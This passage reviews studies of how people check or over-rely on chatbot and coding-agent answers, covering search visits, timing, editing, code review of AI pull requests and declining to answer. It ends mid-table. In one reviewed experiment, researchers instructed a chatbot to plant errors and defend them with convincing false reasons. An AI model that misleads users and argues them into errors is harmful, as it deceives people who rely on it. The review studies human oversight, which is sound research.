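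The analysis may have hidden some successful checks because it adjusted for how difficult participants thought the question was for the chatbot, which they rated after answering. If someone reads that Colombia has more plant species, drops Venezuela as their answer, and then rates the question as hard for the chatbot, the check has changed both the answer and the rating. Adjusting for the rating can then remove some of the check's effect. Leaving the rating out would avoid this, but the analysis would no longer account for people who doubted the chatbot before they looked anything up. It would be better to collect the rating before the check.

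Visits to other AI sources predicted accuracy when the chatbot was right, but not detectably when it was wrong. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, but it would make sense if models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, because another model would then confirm most correct answers and repeat many of the errors. Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting another AI as an alternative to web search, but their own results give reason for caution. People who visited more AI sources overall were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions for which they visited more than usual. This looks more like a difference between people, such as skill at searching, than a benefit of the visits.

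Counting checks would not have revealed two other results. Participants who saw a warm version of the chatbot, with emojis and enthusiastic remarks, agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who saw the neutral version, but they did not check significantly less. People who knew more about chatbots did not check significantly more than others, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

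Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment gives better evidence that sources can help, because the researchers randomly chose which answers included them. They also asked participants not to run their own searches. When sources were present, people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Explanations, the supporting details a model gives for its answer, increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation gives people nothing outside the answer to check it against, although people did rely less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

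This shows that offering sources helped, but the benefit may not have come from opening them, since a list of links may also influence people who never click. People who click on sources differ from people who don't, so comparing their accuracy has the same problem as in Yazan's experiment.

A smaller study in the same paper comes closer to showing what individual checks achieve. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and in 30 cases they checked sources. In seven of these, they answered correctly although ChatGPT had been wrong, and in four they still agreed with its wrong answer. Catching seven of these eleven errors gives a very rough estimate of d. In one of the seven, ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size in a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. The participant first accepted the result and noticed the mistake only after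 looking at the sources.

### The search button and the missing participants

Yazan's question pages had a button that ran the search for the participant. It let people check with one click and reminded them that they could, so the 55% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. Clicking it also opened a search results page, which counted as a visit even if the person glanced at it and closed it. The median was one non-AI page per question, so many of the recorded checks may have involved only the search results page.

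Participants knew about the extension, could see what it recorded and could delete entries. Most people who began the survey left after the introduction. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to the extension and acknowledge that those who stayed may not be representative.

The decision about whose data to keep bears more directly on how many people never check. Yazan and colleagues collected data from 231 people and removed 32 who met at least one of these conditions:

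- They failed more than three of the six attention checks, which asked which option the chatbot had chosen.
- They gave the same answer as the chatbot every time and finished the survey in under 300 seconds.
- They gave nearly identical ratings throughout and consulted neither the chatbot nor any outside source.

Such rules make sense because the survey took about 20 minutes on average, and someone who finished in under five had probably rushed the questionnaires too. A paid participant who just wants to be done also poorly represents someone at home who needs the answer and trusts the chatbot to give it.

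But a researcher would expect people who adopt answers unchecked to accept every answer quickly. The rule about identical ratings is a bigger problem because it removes people partly for not checking, so an experiment that uses it will tend to overstate how much people check.

Removing the 32 people who failed the attention checks could have had a large effect on the result. In the published sample, 63 of 199 people (32%) never opened a non-AI page. If none of the 32 had opened one either, that group would grow to 95 of 231 (41%) and outnumber the 82 people (35%) who always opened one. The 41% is an upper limit, since some of those removed may have looked things up.

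Like Yazan's experiment, Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment excluded many responses. They removed 252 of 656 complete responses (38%) using tests of speed and attention, among other criteria. Their pilots had found poor data quality on the recruitment platform, and some exclusions were clearly necessary. But if low-effort participants also check least, removing that many could considerably change the estimated rate of checking.

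Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting the rate with and without the excluded people. Someone who rushed a questionnaire has given unreliable ratings, but the log of pages they opened is as accurate as anyone else's, unless the participant is a bot. Researchers can also test attention with tasks unrelated to checking, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, and avoid treating agreement with the chatbot as a sign of low effort.

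### Recording why a check failed

Page visits and final answers are not enough to explain why a check failed. The person may have reached a page that repeated the error, or reached a good page and misread it. For each answer with a known error, researchers should record three things separately:

- **Whether the person checked.** The record should include the kind of source, and "none seen" when the log is empty. A short question straight afterwards can ask about phones, colleagues and what the person already knew.
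- **Whether the check could have found the error.** Researchers can save each page or AI reply as the participant saw it. A grader who does not know the participant's final answer then marks whether it contradicts the error, repeats it or does not address it.
- **Whether it did.** Researchers can compare the person's answer before and after the check. Asking for an early answer may make people stick to it, so in some experiments it will be better to ask afterwards what they found.

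For the question about plant biodiversity, with Venezuela as the chatbot's wrong answer, the record might look like this:

| What the participant does | Checked? | Could the check have found the error? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the Wikipedia page that puts Venezuela ahead, and chooses Venezuela | Yes | No | No |
| Opens newer statistics that put Colombia ahead, and still chooses Venezuela | Yes | Yes | No |
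| Opens the newer statistics, and switches to Colombia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opens nothing, and chooses Colombia | None seen | Unknown | Unknown: the person may have known the answer or guessed |
| Opens nothing, and chooses Venezuela | None seen | Unknown | No |

Yazan's count of non-AI pages would treat the people in the top three rows alike, provided that they opened the same number of pages.

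Suppose people check 60 of 100 wrong answers, a checking rate of 60%. In 30 of those checks they reach a page that contradicts the error, and in 24 of the 30 they correct their answer, so they catch only 24 of the 100 errors. The chance that a single check catches the error, d, is 24 out of 60, or 40%, because half of the checks reach a useful page and four-fifths of those succeed. A more prominent search button might raise the number of checks to 80, but if sources and readers stayed the same, people would still catch only 32 errors. Links to pages that settle the question would help more, because people would catch 48 errors if all 60 checks reached such a page.

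In the spacecraft simulations, researchers could tell from the click log whether a check could have exposed the wrong diagnosis. On the open web, somebody has to grade the pages afterwards, which is manageable for an experiment with a few fixed questions. Yazan's participants made about 2,000 visits to non-AI pages, but there were only six questions, so many of these visits were probably to the same pages.

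When the chatbot is right, the same record shows whether the person found a page that contradicted the correct answer, and whether they dropped the answer because of it. Researchers can use those cases to estimate f, the chance that a check leads someone to reject a correct answer, which is also an input to the cost rule.

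## Timing how fast people act on an answer

People who open no sources may still check an answer by thinking about it, which takes time. Time to action can therefore give evidence of checking that a count of cross-checks would leave out. It is also easy to record, since most software already logs when an answer appeared and when the user did something with it. But a short time rules out only a slow check, and people may also take a long time to act without checking the answer at all.

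### Where to start and stop the clock

Researchers can time at least four different intervals, and each can overstate or understate how long a person had to check.

| Interval | Why it may be too long | Why it may be too short |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer to first copy | The person leaves the tab open and does something else. | The person copies the text in order to read it elsewhere. |
| Complete answer to acceptance, such as clicking "accept" | The person is planning the next step. | The person accepts the text to see it in place, and reads it then. |
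| Complete answer to submission of a decision | The person is editing or filling in a form. | The person read most of the answer while it was still appearing. |
| Total task time, from seeing the question to submitting a decision | It includes understanding the question, writing the prompt and waiting. | The person checks after submitting. |

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model generates them. Suppose an answer takes 15 seconds to appear and the user copies it 5 seconds after the last word. Timing from the last word gives 5 seconds, and timing from the first gives 20. Researchers need both measurements because the user could read while the answer was streaming, but no faster than the words appeared.

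Idle tabs distort the mean time people take to act on an answer. If nine people act after 20 seconds and a tenth person goes to lunch and acts after 40 minutes, the mean is over four minutes, while the median is still 20 seconds. A common remedy is to count only the time when the chatbot's tab is in view, but this also discards the time people spend looking things up in other tabs, so the most careful users may appear the fastest.

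Longer answers take longer to read, so if a chatbot's answers become shorter, people will probably act on them faster even if they are just as careful. Dividing the time by the number of words helps if people read the whole answer, but it misleads if they are looking for one line, because the time then depends on how easily they can find it.

### A floor on reading time

Most adults read about 250 words a minute, so a 300-word answer takes them about 72 seconds. If the whole answer appears at once and someone accepts it after 10 seconds, they did not read it in full.

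Streaming can change that conclusion, because people can read an answer as it appears. If the answer took 15 seconds to appear and the person accepted it 10 seconds later, they had 25 seconds and would still have needed to read 720 words a minute to finish it. If it took a minute to appear, they had 70 seconds and could have read all of it at an ordinary speed.

People can check an answer without reading all of it. If someone acts after ten seconds, and the line they need is 15 words long, reading it might take under four seconds, leaving about six to find it and compare it with what they already know. A reading-time floor, the minimum time needed to read the whole answer, is therefore more useful for long answers in which every part matters, such as a contract, than for answers that contain one fact and a lot of padding. Taking longer than the floor doesn't show that someone read the answer,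 since people can look at a page without reading it. Researchers have to use answers they know to be wrong to test whether a particular threshold identifies people who miss errors.

### Faster choices between cars

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured both total task time and accuracy. In their first experiment, run in 2023, 90 people imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The right answer was the SUV with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered each query independently of earlier ones.

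The first four pairs were routine. The fifth always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up when the task required the figure with the seats folded down.

| Estimated average | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, routine pairs | 92% | 95% |
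| Right choices, 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |

On the routine pairs, people using the model took about half as long as people using the search engine and were about as accurate. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People using the model also asked for more in each query, often having it compare both vehicles and do the division. People using the search engine did that work themselves, so the shorter total task time does not show that people using the model gave the answer less thought.

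Whether the time saved justifies the extra mistakes depends on how common hard questions are. Using the language model saved 1.8 minutes per choice, or 180 minutes per 100 choices. If one question in five is as hard as the 4Runner pair, as in the experiment, those 100 choices include about nine extra mistakes, so people save about 20 minutes per extra mistake. That is too little to justify a mistake in choosing a car. If only one question in a hundred is that hard, they save about six and a half hours per extra mistake.

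Of the 51 people who used the language model on the 4Runner pair, 27 received a wrong answer and all 27 made the wrong choice. The other 24 received accurate answers and chose correctly. Most people (30) made only one query, and 23 of them got a wrong answer, mostly after pasting in the task's question unchanged. All eleven people who made at least four queries chose correctly.

None of those eleven people, who look like careful checkers, caught an error, because every response they received was accurate. They probably asked for the measurements separately, which the model handled better. Spatharioti and colleagues found that nobody who received a wrong answer went back to ask about a specific vehicle or measurement. People who made more queries tended to make better choices, but there was no sign that they were verifying the answers.

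In the second experiment, 120 people made three choices using GPT-3, an older model. The researchers chose it because they could obtain the probability it assigned to each piece of text it generated. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green. The model again tended to be wrong about the last pair.

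| On the hard pair | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Both groups with highlighting took longer over the hard pair, but the plain-text group did not. Nineteen people in the plain-text group began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly. All 19 were right on the second pair and wrong on the third, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question on either pair. This drop in accuracy would have been hard to detect from their timing or number of queries.

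Among people who saw highlighting and began the same way, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up on the second pair, compared with 15 of 31 on the third. So people spent the extra time mostly where it was needed. However, the experiment made follow-ups unusually likely to succeed. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. They also chose a pair on which the model's wrong figures tended to have low probabilities. In ordinary use, a model may assign a high probability to a wrong figure and may repeat the mistake when asked again.

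Another weakness of total task time is that people speed up with practice. Participants in the second experiment averaged 3.3 minutes on the first pair and 1.8 on the second, although both were routine. A company that saw a similar drop in the weeks after launching a chatbot might blame complacency when its users had just learned how the product worked.

### Why someone might accept an answer quickly

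Suppose a log shows that someone accepted a 200-word answer after 8 seconds. They may have been in a hurry, already known the answer, found the question easy, or planned to check later. Each explanation predicts something different in other data.

| Explanation | What the other data would show |
|---|---|
| Haste | The person had given a different answer beforehand, switches just as quickly on questions that others find hard, and never returns to the text. |
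| Prior knowledge | The person had given the same answer beforehand. |
| An easy item | Most people accept this answer quickly, and most get the question right without a model. |
| A postponed check | The person tests or edits the text before it has any consequences. |

Asking for an answer beforehand is the most direct way to identify prior knowledge. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer difficult reasoning questions alone before showing them a language model's advice. In about 13% of cases, the person had already chosen the option that the model went on to recommend. Someone who sticks with that option after a glance at the advice has not adopted it in any worrying sense. (They may still have been wrong, in which case person and model made the same mistake.)

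Asking people to answer a question before they see the model's answer makes them think about it, so they may rely on the model less than they normally would. Researchers could limit this by asking for a prior answer on only a random sample of questions and comparing how fast people act on those questions and on the rest.

Item difficulty is useful only if researchers specify who finds the item difficult. The 4Runner pair was hard for the model, but to participants it looked like any other pair. The plain-text group's failure to slow down therefore shows only that nothing alerted them. To test for haste, researchers need to measure whether people take longer over questions they recognise as difficult.

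Comparing each person's time on an answer with their own usual time controls for differences in reading speed. If someone usually spends 40 seconds on answers of this length but spent 8 on this one, something about the answer or the situation was different. Either an easy question or a looming deadline would produce this change, so it is ambiguous without the other data. Someone who spends 8 seconds on every answer may be a fast reader or a careless one, and how often they catch known errors would help to decide which.

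### Programmers who accept code first and check it later

A timer that stops when a programmer accepts a suggestion can badly mismeasure checking, because the programmer may check the code later. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code in grey text as they typed. Each spent up to about 20 minutes on a task, then watched a recording and labelled what they had been doing in each short segment. The label "deferring thought" meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it, but planning to check it later.

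Programmers used this label 61 times. Some wanted to see the code with its usual colours, which appeared only after they accepted it. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and couldn't judge a line until they had seen the rest. The deferred suggestions were not significantly longer than others, although the researchers had guessed that people might postpone checking longer ones.

For suggestions that programmers accepted in this way, Mozannar and colleagues estimated an average verification time of 3.25 seconds when they stopped the clock at acceptance. When they included later checking, the average rose to 15.21 seconds and the median rose from about 2 seconds to 6.5. Stopping at acceptance therefore left out almost four-fifths of the average verification time. Even when programmers had been verifying a suggestion before accepting it, they verified it again afterwards 19% of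 the time.

Programmers later edited 53% of suggestions when they had deferred checking them, compared with 18% when they had checked first. They apparently did carry out many of the postponed checks and found something to change, although they might also have edited a deferred suggestion because it was unfinished. The "deferred" label covers only people who meant to check later, so the study gives no rate for those who never intended to. The study was also small, and its tasks had none of the consequences of real work.

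Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. This reflects how useful the suggestions were better than the share accepted does, because it leaves out code that people accepted only to look at. It would be a misleading measure of checking, because a programmer who never looked at the accepted code again would have a survival rate of 100%. Recording the tests people run and the edits they make would measure checking better, though it would still miss someone who reread the code and found nothing wrong.

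Newer tools write much larger pieces of code, which take longer to check fully. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research organisation METR, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations they got from Cursor, an AI code editor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. In recordings of 44 tasks, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

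By 2026, many developers were using agents, which carry out a whole task and hand over the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 56% of the developers surveyed said they inspected the changed lines, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. The two studies had different participants and questions, so the 75% and 56% figures don't establish a decline.

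*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of change. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that colleagues usually review before they are added. In June 2025 the company set out to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The total number of pull requests eventually rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

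| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests each month as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems, but it seems unlikely that reviewers had time for twice as many careful readings. Checking fell as measured by human reviews alone, but it may have increased if automated reviews also count, since a review by another model is a cross-check.

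A postponed check can also be missed because each person relies on someone else to do it. The author might accept code quickly because a colleague will review it, and the colleague might approve it quickly because they assume the author and an AI reviewer have already looked. He and colleagues did not record what authors checked before submitting their code, so their data cannot show how often this happened.

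Comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month at one company, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They also attracted about 9% more human comments, which suggests reviewers engaged with them more. But the interval includes the time a change spends waiting for someone to return to it, and the researchers also attribute the delay to a review bottleneck. Time alone would therefore have been misleading, because a longer interval can mean more reading, a longer queue or both.

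Although human review was thinner, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They also warn that counting reversals misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so its figures may not be typical.

Evidence from public code is mixed. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that many agent-generated pull requests receive no human review. When people do review AI-generated code, they may review it more closely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that, in studies of agents' pull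 requests merged without comment, code quality did not explain the lack of comment, which suggests that developers were not simply saving discussion for weaker code.

Researchers can avoid mistaking a delayed check for no check by measuring the time until an error could do harm. For code, this is usually when someone merges it or runs it on real data, not when a programmer presses a key to accept it. Anything the programmer or a colleague does before then can still count as a check.

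### Extra time without better judgement

If acting quickly sometimes means people have not thought enough, slowing them down might help. Bo and colleagues tested three ways of changing a model's advice, two of which made people spend longer on it. Their 400 participants answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering each question alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers made about half of the LSAT advice wrong.

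One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. A second saw a sentence reminding them to verify it, and a third saw the model's least certain words in red or pink. The fourth saw an argument or calculation that stopped before the answer, so they had to work out the recommendation.

The results below are for LSAT questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the rate at which people switched to correct advice divided by the rate at which they switched to wrong advice, so a higher ratio means better judgement.

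| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio | Time on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain advice** | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | Baseline |
| **Reminder** | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | About the same |
| **Highlighting** | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | Longer |
| **Unstated answer** | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | Longest |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio, and it barely affected how long people took. Highlighting and the unstated answer made people follow wrong advice less often, but seem to have done the same for correct advice, so most of the extra time reflected general caution. The unstated answer's ratio is close to the reminder's, and a larger experiment might have found that it helped too. The reminder's advantage is uncertain because it was found in one of many comparisons, it did not appear in the estimation task, and people may learn to ignore a sentence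 that follows every answer.

In the estimation task, people whose advice left the answer unstated spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people with plain advice, relative to the time they took on their first answer. Much of the extra time was probably arithmetic, since they had to finish the model's calculation themselves, though some apparently didn't. If any move towards the model's number counts as reliance, people with the unstated answer relied on good advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people who saw the number. But they resisted bad advice more often, at 43% compared with 15%. None of the three changes significantly improved the ratio in this task.

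These comparisons between groups show that a design can slow people down without clearly improving their judgement, but they don't show that people who choose to take longer gain nothing from it.

Highlighting doubled accuracy on Spatharioti and colleagues' hard pair but did little to improve judgement in Bo's experiment. The experiments differed in many ways, but the most important difference may be that Spatharioti's participants could ask for a red number again, and the tool would then usually give them the right one. Bo's participants could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers had told them not to consult anything else. They could use their extra time only to reread the same argument, which may not have helped much if they had missed its flaw the first time.

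## Signs of deliberation in copying, editing and declining to answer

Researchers also look for signs of thought in what people do with a chatbot's answer, because the time a person spends on the answer doesn't show whether they thought about it.

An alternative is to ask people to think aloud, as Kim and colleagues did with their 16 ChatGPT users, but this can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tried it in pilots and found that people stopped talking when nobody supervised them, while supervision made the task more demanding. When participants were asked to label their actions afterwards, they often repeated what they had done without giving reasons.

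That leaves the traces people produce anyway, each of which has more than one explanation.

| Trace | Why it may show deliberation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the task before asking | The person is working out what a good answer needs. | The instructions are long or confusing. |
| Forming an answer before asking | The person has something to compare the model's answer with. | The person only wants help with the wording. |
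| Editing after pasting | The person must have read at least part of the text. | The person is fixing the format or cutting words. |
| Returning to the answer | The person is testing it again. | The person is copying it out bit by bit. |
| Pausing | The person is thinking about the answer. | Something has interrupted them. |
| Withholding judgment | The person has decided that the evidence is too weak. | The person doesn't want to make the effort. |

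### From clicks to clusters

Liu and colleagues recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them three kinds of task to do with a chatbot built on GPT-4. They planted errors in its answers and instructed it to defend them if challenged. Participants had 15 minutes for each of these:

- Ranking 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert. Participants did one scenario with the chatbot, which gave a wrong ranking, and the other without it.
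- Summarising a 700-word article about sneezing. The researchers had chosen 11 facts for the chatbot to alter.
- Planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had prepared 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city.

For the summary and the trip, a person's overreliance score was the fraction of planted errors that appeared in their final text. For the ranking, the score was based on how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it.

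A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying, pasting and pauses longer than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 60 to 70 people for each task. They cut each log into windows of six lengths, from 10 to 60 seconds, and started a new window every second.

They then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, to turn each window into 64 numbers. Windows with similar sequences of actions should get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped windows with similar numbers, without using the overreliance scores.

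This produced 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 in which scores in a training set matched those in a test set. In 18 of these, scores were significantly higher or lower than in the other windows from the same task. They looked at the 20 most typical sequences in each selected cluster, compared them with what participants had written about their strategies, and described five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance | Participants |
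|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, usually whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text | 32 |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Pattern not found | Scrolled through the task page, typically starting about 16 or 17 seconds in | 22 and 13 |
| Returning to the answer | Ranking | Switched between pages 3 or 4 times in 10 seconds, consulting the chatbot for each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items without going back | 25 |
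| Finding a place to edit | Summary | Scrolled quickly to a prominent place and copied or pasted a long passage | Moved to particular words or sentences and changed them | 34 |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat | Pattern not found | 9 |

(The participant numbers come from the paper's own summary of the patterns. Its text sometimes gives slightly different ones, such as 36 instead of 32 for copying.)

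Reading the article first is most directly connected to catching errors, because someone who knows what it says about sneezing can notice when the chatbot changes it. Several people with low scores also said they had formed an answer before asking. One had "a rough outline in my mind", and another had imagined being in Copenhagen and exploring things that interested them.

None of the patterns appeared in all three tasks, and only one, reading first, appeared in two. The same person could also behave differently from one task to the next, so a company could misjudge a user by labelling them careless after a single task. Liu and colleagues cite one participant both as a high overrelier who followed the chatbot's ranking and as a low overrelier who "fixed" its summary using their own understanding of the article.

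The five patterns also leave out web searches, although the researchers designed the trip task to require them. The extension recorded when people switched to another tab in the chatbot's window, but the patterns describe only what people did on the task page and in the chat.

### How far the patterns can be trusted

The analysis gives every window the score for the whole task. Suppose someone spends three minutes pasting in the chatbot's itinerary unread, then twelve minutes looking up every price. Their final score is low, so the analysis counts the three minutes of pasting as the behaviour of a careful person. The method can show which behaviours tend to accompany a bad final result, but not when somebody stopped thinking.

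The one-minute windows also overlap, each sharing 59 seconds with the next, so a 15-minute log contains 841 of them. Each person still has only one score, so 70 people supply 70 scores even though their logs contain almost 59,000 windows. The significance tests appear to compare windows instead of people, which would make differences look much more certain than they are.

Overlap matters even more for the test set. If the researchers had assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, the minute starting at 3:00 could be in the training set and the minute starting at 3:01 in the test set, both from the same person and with the same score. The clusters would then appear to predict overreliance even if they could not predict it for new people.

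The paper's appendix doesn't make clear whether this happened. Liu and colleagues say they validated the autoencoders by leaving out one participant at a time, but they don't say whether they also split the data by participant for the clustering. The results suggest they may have, because a random split should have let nearly every cluster pass, and 100 of the 154 failed. But they used the test set to choose which clusters to keep, so some of the 54 that passed may have done so by luck. They would need to test those clusters on a new group of people to find out, and they say they have too little data for a predictive model.

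Copying more also tends to raise the score, even when people check equally carefully, because the score divides the errors in someone's final text by all the errors planted, including those the person never came across. Suppose two people each catch half of the errors they meet while planning the trip. One copies a lot of the chatbot's text, meets 16 of the 20 errors and keeps eight, scoring 0.4. The other copies less, meets six and keeps three, scoring 0.15. The first person looks far more overreliant, though both were equally careful. Dividing by the errors each person met would remove this effect, and might shrink the difference in scores between people who paste five or six times a minute and those who paste one to three times.

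The ranking score has a different flaw. Everyone who copies the chatbot's list exactly gets the same result with the chatbot, so differences in their overreliance scores depend only on how well they did alone. If two people copy the list, the one who knows more about survival will tend to get the higher overreliance score. That makes sense if overreliance means giving up a better answer of one's own, but it makes the score a poor guide to how much thought people gave the list.

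Some patterns are based on very few people. The pattern of returning to the chatbot for each item comes from a cluster of seven high scorers, compared with 17 low scorers who did the opposite.

The time limit may also have produced some of the behaviour. The researchers made the task hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish in 15 minutes, and told them to use it. Pasting whole paragraphs is a sensible way to finish a low-stakes task on time, and the same people might edit carefully if they were actually going to Copenhagen. Liu and colleagues accept that time pressure, motivation and expertise could explain some of their findings.

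### The people who hesitated

The nine hesitators paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text as they wrote to the chatbot. This pattern appeared only in clusters with high overreliance, although it is consistent with careful thought. The hesitators are therefore the most difficult case for treating a pause as a sign of scrutiny.

Their messages show that at least some had good reasons for doubt. One participant in this cluster asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The experts had ranked a box of matches last, while the chatbot's planted ranking put it third. Another participant disagreed with the chatbot's results, discussed the reasons with it, and reported that "it convinced me".

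Liu and colleagues interpret this as noticing a possible problem without acting on it, because the participants didn't look for an outside source. But the rules of the ranking task did not allow outside information. Participants could compare the answer with what they knew and question the chatbot, and the hesitators seem to have done both. The chatbot had instructions to give convincing false reasons, so asking it more questions exposed them to more persuasion.

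Some people who pause before sending another message may have checked the answer, and the check failed. In a log, they would look the same as someone who paused to answer the door and then struggled to phrase a question, so a pause does not prove that someone checked the answer. Researchers would learn more from reading the messages people send after a pause than from timing the pause.

### Editing a fact and remembering it

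If people edit text because they have thought about it, they should at least know what it says. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TraceMind* with 62 people who used a chatbot to write an announcement or a post seeking a roommate. After each person submitted a draft, software split it into single facts and asked multiple-choice questions about up to 20 of them. People answered 74% of the 1,187 questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

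People recognised facts they had copied word for word from the chatbot about as often as facts they had reworded when adding them to the draft (73.7% and 74.5%). Editing the facts afterwards made a bigger difference. They recognised 67.7% of those they never edited, 76.3% of those they edited once and 79.4% of those they edited repeatedly.

These results suggest that verbatim pasting is a weak sign of inattention. Editing is a somewhat better sign of attention, but people still recognised two-thirds of the facts they didn't edit, so the lack of an edit is weak evidence that someone overlooked a particular fact. People may also edit the parts they already care about, in which case the editing didn't cause them to remember more.

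Returning to a fact was also associated with better recognition, but in Liu and colleagues' ranking task, repeatedly returning to the chatbot's answer was associated with overreliance. A count of returns does not distinguish between someone who goes back to reconsider a sentence and someone who is copying a list one item at a time and needs the next item.

Mei and colleagues also tried to predict which facts people would recognise. They tested each prediction method on people whose data had not been used to train it. Liu and colleagues' appendix does not make clear whether they did the same. Given one recognised fact and one missed fact, a method using counts of scrolls, clicks, copies and edits, plus time on screen, would rank them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method using only the text and its context, with no record of editing or mouse movements, was correct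 65% of the time. Mei and colleagues' own system reached 81% by tracking each fact through the chat and every version of the draft, and by measuring how the mouse moved near it.

Simple counts of behaviour may therefore add little, while detailed traces can be informative. But to collect those traces, a company would have to record far more about its users, including nearly everything they write and where they move the mouse.

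People can recognise a fact without having checked it. Someone can remember that a lecture starts at 2 p.m. without having asked whether it does. The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show whether people who edited more would have caught more mistakes. The quiz also came straight after the task, which favoured whatever people had looked at near the end. They recognised more of the facts they reviewed in the final stage, but fresh memory could explain that just as well as careful review.

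People's confidence ratings helped predict whether they were right, but were not fully reliable. People were right 92% of the time when they gave the highest rating and 10% of the time when they gave the lowest. In the 102 cases where they were confident but wrong, they had gone back to the fact in the draft about 43% of the time, compared with 57% when they were confident and right.

Researchers would also learn more if they separated kinds of editing. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment that looked at whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected a model's text when writing data from source documents. It appears to be the one reported in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024). A simple log would record both correcting a planted error and adding a cheerful opening line as typing after a paste, but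 only the correction is direct evidence that someone noticed the error.

Eye tracking could show whether someone looked at a sentence, but researchers would still have to interpret what the look meant. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Maes and Amores (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with one that used people's eye movements to guess where they had struggled while reading. The 36 participants recalled more with the gaze-aware assistant, but described problems when it misread their gaze. The experiment did not compare gaze with click logs, so it does not show what a pause in a log means.

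### Fewer people said they didn't know

Declining to answer is a more explicit sign of deliberation than a pause, because the person has to decide that they don't know enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people declined in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", blank responses and random typing as withheld judgment, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

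The researchers chose the questions so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. In the first experiment, people withheld judgment on 36% of questions without the model and 6% when they could ask it. Because the live model sometimes failed to respond, the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Withholding judgment cost nothing. Participants could choose whether to see the model's answer in experiments 2 and 3, but in experiment 4 it appeared automatically.

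| Experiment | Withheld without AI | Withheld with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
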